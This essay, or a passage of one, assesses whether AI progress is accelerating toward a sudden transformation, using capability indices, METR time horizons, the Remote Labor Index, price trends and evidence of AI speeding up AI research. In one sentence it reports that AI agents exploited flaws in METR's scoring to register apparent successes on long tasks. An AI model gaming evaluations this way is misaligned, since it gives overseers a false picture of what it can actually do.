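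Nordhaus derived six predictions from his model, and the data contradicted four of them. *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the results. The model predicted, for example, that productivity growth would be speeding up, but it was slowing down. Capital's share of income was rising, as predicted, but far too slowly for a singularity to be close. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

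Nordhaus's tests show that decades of cheaper computing had not made economic growth accelerate, but they could give little warning of a sudden acceleration. In Hanson's illustration of a new era beginning in 2041, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Nordhaus's article also appeared before AI chatbots came into wide use, although the 2026 evidence from Jones and colleagues that productivity grows in equal steps also suggests no acceleration.

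Steady exponential progress in computing therefore isn't enough to predict a break in economic growth. Computation became about 100 million times cheaper between 1969 and 2006, yet the US economy stayed on its long-run growth path. A break requires growth to strengthen its own cause, as it did in Kremer's model by increasing the population, and as it would if machines took over a rising share of research and other work. Such a feedback can produce a sudden acceleration, but it can also fail long before the date at which its equation reaches infinity, as the feedback between output and population did when birth rates fell.

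## AI capability trends and the prediction of a sudden transformation

By October 2026, AI was speeding up AI development at one leading company, so the previously missing feedback between output and research may have begun to form. AI capabilities have also improved faster since 2024 than before. But no measure yet shows a sudden transformation, and the shape of the trend depends on the scale researchers use.

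### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Training compute has grown exponentially since 2020, about fivefold a year, but it is an input and does not measure what a model can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability. The website Globaia explains that it combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, so it can still tell models apart after they have mastered some of the tests. The method resembles exam scoring. Each model has an ability θ, each test has a difficulty b and a slope a, and the model's expected score is

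p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Rearranging gives the odds of success:

p/(1 − p) = e^(a(θ − b)).

Each extra point of ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If a is 0.1 per point, 14 points multiply the odds by about four, enough to raise a score from 20% to 50%. Linear growth on this index is exponential growth in the odds of success, and both descriptions are equally correct. The units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

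Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The new trend line also starts 4.7 points above the old one, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate.

The trend could have sped up gradually rather than suddenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to early data and checking its forecasts for the next six months. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, but several accelerating curves did almost as well. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside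 tools. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

The size and date of the break are also uncertain. In an earlier analysis of older data, Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024 and estimated growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

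Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the current record of 174. The straight line predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the expected range. One score isn't enough to tell whether the trend has steepened again.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, grows exponentially. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do most of the tasks while being timed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR finds the horizon by fitting an S-curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

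Doubling times have been shorter in recent years. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 update, and the last comes from its November update, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
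| November 2026 update, with longer tasks | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The first three rows suggest super-exponential growth, but the last doesn't continue the pattern. A change to a faster exponential around 2024 fits all four rows at least as well as super-exponential growth does. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks. Its January revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

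OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could finish tasks that take a person 5.3 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the length of the tasks AI can finish doubled 2.9 times in less than a year.

These lengths are much less certain than the rate of growth. In January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because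 the agents had exploited flaws in the scoring.

Even if AI's time horizon grew hyperbolically, AI would not have to become infinitely capable. An AI that succeeded on at least half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon, yet it might be no better than a good human professional.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most jobs lack. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added tasks that need judgment (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

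*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI time horizons, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, inferred from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios for the best models imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

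A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmarks by only a year and a half. Naam argues that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than that, which would make the lag grow. But his OpenAI growth figures cover only June to October, and a horizon at 80% success is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of a company's requests were impossible as written, even a perfect AI could succeed on at most 80% of them.

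*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%. This is strong evidence that recent gains extend beyond tidy programming problems, although a client would still have to reject most of Fable 5.2's work.

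### The price of a given ability

AI of a fixed quality is getting cheaper much faster than computing is. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on three benchmarks from April 2024 to October 2025. Using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, halving every four to five months.

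To find how much of this came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, the researchers attributed a threefold yearly improvement to algorithms.

How fast prices fell varied greatly with the level of performance. On one set of science questions, the price of a score in the top range fell 31-fold a year, while that of a score in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data on programming to rule out no progress at all. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and write out much longer reasoning, so buyers have spent much of the saving on better answers.

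Training has become more efficient too. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They compared the growth in capability with the growth in training compute and attributed the difference to better software. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this efficiency gain has the same effect as increasing training compute 30-fold each year. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 53% of that growth (1.79 of 3.40).

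Software's share may be larger still. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have usually been too high. If those estimates have also exaggerated the growth of training compute, Ho and colleagues underestimated software's contribution. For example, if compute had grown threefold a year, software would have to account for a tenfold gain to produce the same total.

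### Crossing a threshold

Steady progress can produce a sudden change if automating a task is useful only above a certain level of reliability. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An AI that makes a mistake on 4% of steps finishes the job only 2% of the time. If its error rate falls exponentially, halving every six months, it finishes 13% of jobs after half a year, 37% after a year and 78% after two years.

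The success rate on the Remote Labor Index may have passed through the steep part of such a curve. The odds of success rose 27-fold in about a year. If they rose by the same factor every year, the success rate would have been 0.1% in 2024 and would reach about 95% in late 2027. Two data points can't establish this trend, and some projects may require abilities that agents won't gain at that pace.

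Work consists of thousands of tasks with different thresholds for automation. If AI crosses them one after another over twenty years, total output rises smoothly, even if AI's performance on individual tasks jumps. The threshold argument therefore holds only if many important tasks become automatable at nearly the same time. That could happen if they all depend on the same missing ability, such as noticing one's own mistakes.

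Sudden jumps in technology do happen, but they are uncommon. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers several dozen historical trends and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It identifies ten jumps of more than a century, including those made by the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The first nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by about 7,000 years, but did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. The investigation probably overstates how common jumps are, because its researchers chose many of the trends after hearing that they might contain one.

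By this standard, the arrival of reasoning models was not a jump, since it brought only about nine months of progress at once. The standard is demanding for such a fast-moving field, because ten years of progress at the old pace would be more than 60 points on Epoch AI's index. Still, AI progress so far has been fairly smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much larger training runs might bring a very large jump that year. Companies did scale up their training, and capabilities improved somewhat faster than before, but there was no such jump.

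### When AI speeds up AI research

Vinge's feedback loop would be a more general cause of a sudden transformation. The knowledge equation, dA/dt = δ·S·A^φ, gives the condition for it, with A now standing for the efficiency of AI software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, effort S is therefore proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ. Growth then speeds up if φ is above 0, the same threshold as in Aghion and colleagues' simplest model of full automation.

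Forecasters usually state this condition in terms of the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. In this equation r = 1/(1 − φ), so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

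| r | φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 2.8 times | 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.2 times | 6 years |
| 1 | 0 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.61 times | 8 months |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. As the table shows, progress could either speed up or slow down within that range. A rough calculation from the six-fold yearly gain in efficiency is also inconclusive, because r was 1.6 if research effort grew three-fold a year and 0.8 if it grew ten-fold. Companies keep most of the data on their research effort secret.

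The need for computing power to run experiments raises the threshold for r. If researchers and experiments matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by a factor of only √2, so r would have to be above 2. With more chips each year, progress could stay fast even with r below 2, but the feedback alone wouldn't sustain the acceleration.

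### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the speed-up. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

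A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Better software is only part of progress, so software must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the total. The growth rates above give a similar answer: if compute keeps its pace, software must improve 2.9 times as fast.
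2. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up software research 2- to 3-fold with the same computing power takes the square of that in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure is now ten-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is consistent with this, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

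Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes the speed-up mainly to AI. The finding still deserves considerable weight, because METR saw the data and had not expected so much acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Progress can double in pace without continuing to accelerate. If AI multiplied research labour ten-fold once and the multiple then stayed the same, progress would speed up, then slow again as ideas got harder to find. Cotra's headline that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. Mowshowitz reports that the acceleration since October 2025 is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. The data for public models are consistent with a single jump followed by a return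 to the old rate of progress.

AI is already good at a part of research that people had expected to remain human. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. METR's staff, however, found no AI-designed test useful. The two results are compatible, because TasteVal's experiments end in a measurable improvement, while judging a new test requires deciding what is worth measuring. How much of AI research resembles each task is one of the most important unknowns.

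### What could slow the feedback

Even if AI comes up with experiments faster, one that trains a model for a month will still take a month. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The number of AI agents that companies can run as researchers may therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for their experiments. In a study of trends to 2030, Epoch AI judged that limits on chips, electricity and data could probably be overcome.

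Tasks that AI can't do may be a tighter limit. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled the case in which coding and other research work can't replace each other. If the other work takes half of a researcher's time, making coding instant would at most double output, just as Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from adding cores to a chip. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If Cotra is right, a ten-fold labour speed-up would mean that AI has already taken over or accelerated at least nine-tenths of the work.

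Outside AI companies, adoption is slower. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), only 16% of US employees use AI daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before.

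The labour market shows little sign of a transformation. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 0.13% of American jobs, while data-centre construction has added about 319,000 jobs above trend. But some occupations are shrinking. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

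Sales of AI are growing far faster than its measured effect on other companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year. But $17 billion is less than a thousandth of quarterly world output, so even at this rate it would take several more years for the revenue to become a significant share.

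Slow adoption is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weaker evidence that it has not transformed AI research. The companies that build AI use it earlier and more heavily than anyone else, and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development could run inside them for some time before it affected employment or profits elsewhere.

### How far apart forecasters are

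Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Anthropic's research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected much slower change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) answered 2047.

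Part of this gap of more than twenty years exists because the questions were different. Automating AI research requires success in one field, while the panel's milestone requires success in every non-physical occupation, including the slowest to automate. The panel also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and before agents reached 41% on the Remote Labor Index.

Recent forecasts of software ability have tended to be too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, when one model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is close to the top of her range. But even a good forecast of software ability may not predict economic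 change well. Computing costs fell rapidly for 37 years with no lasting effect on US growth.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compared the company's staff with the American public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of responding staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.
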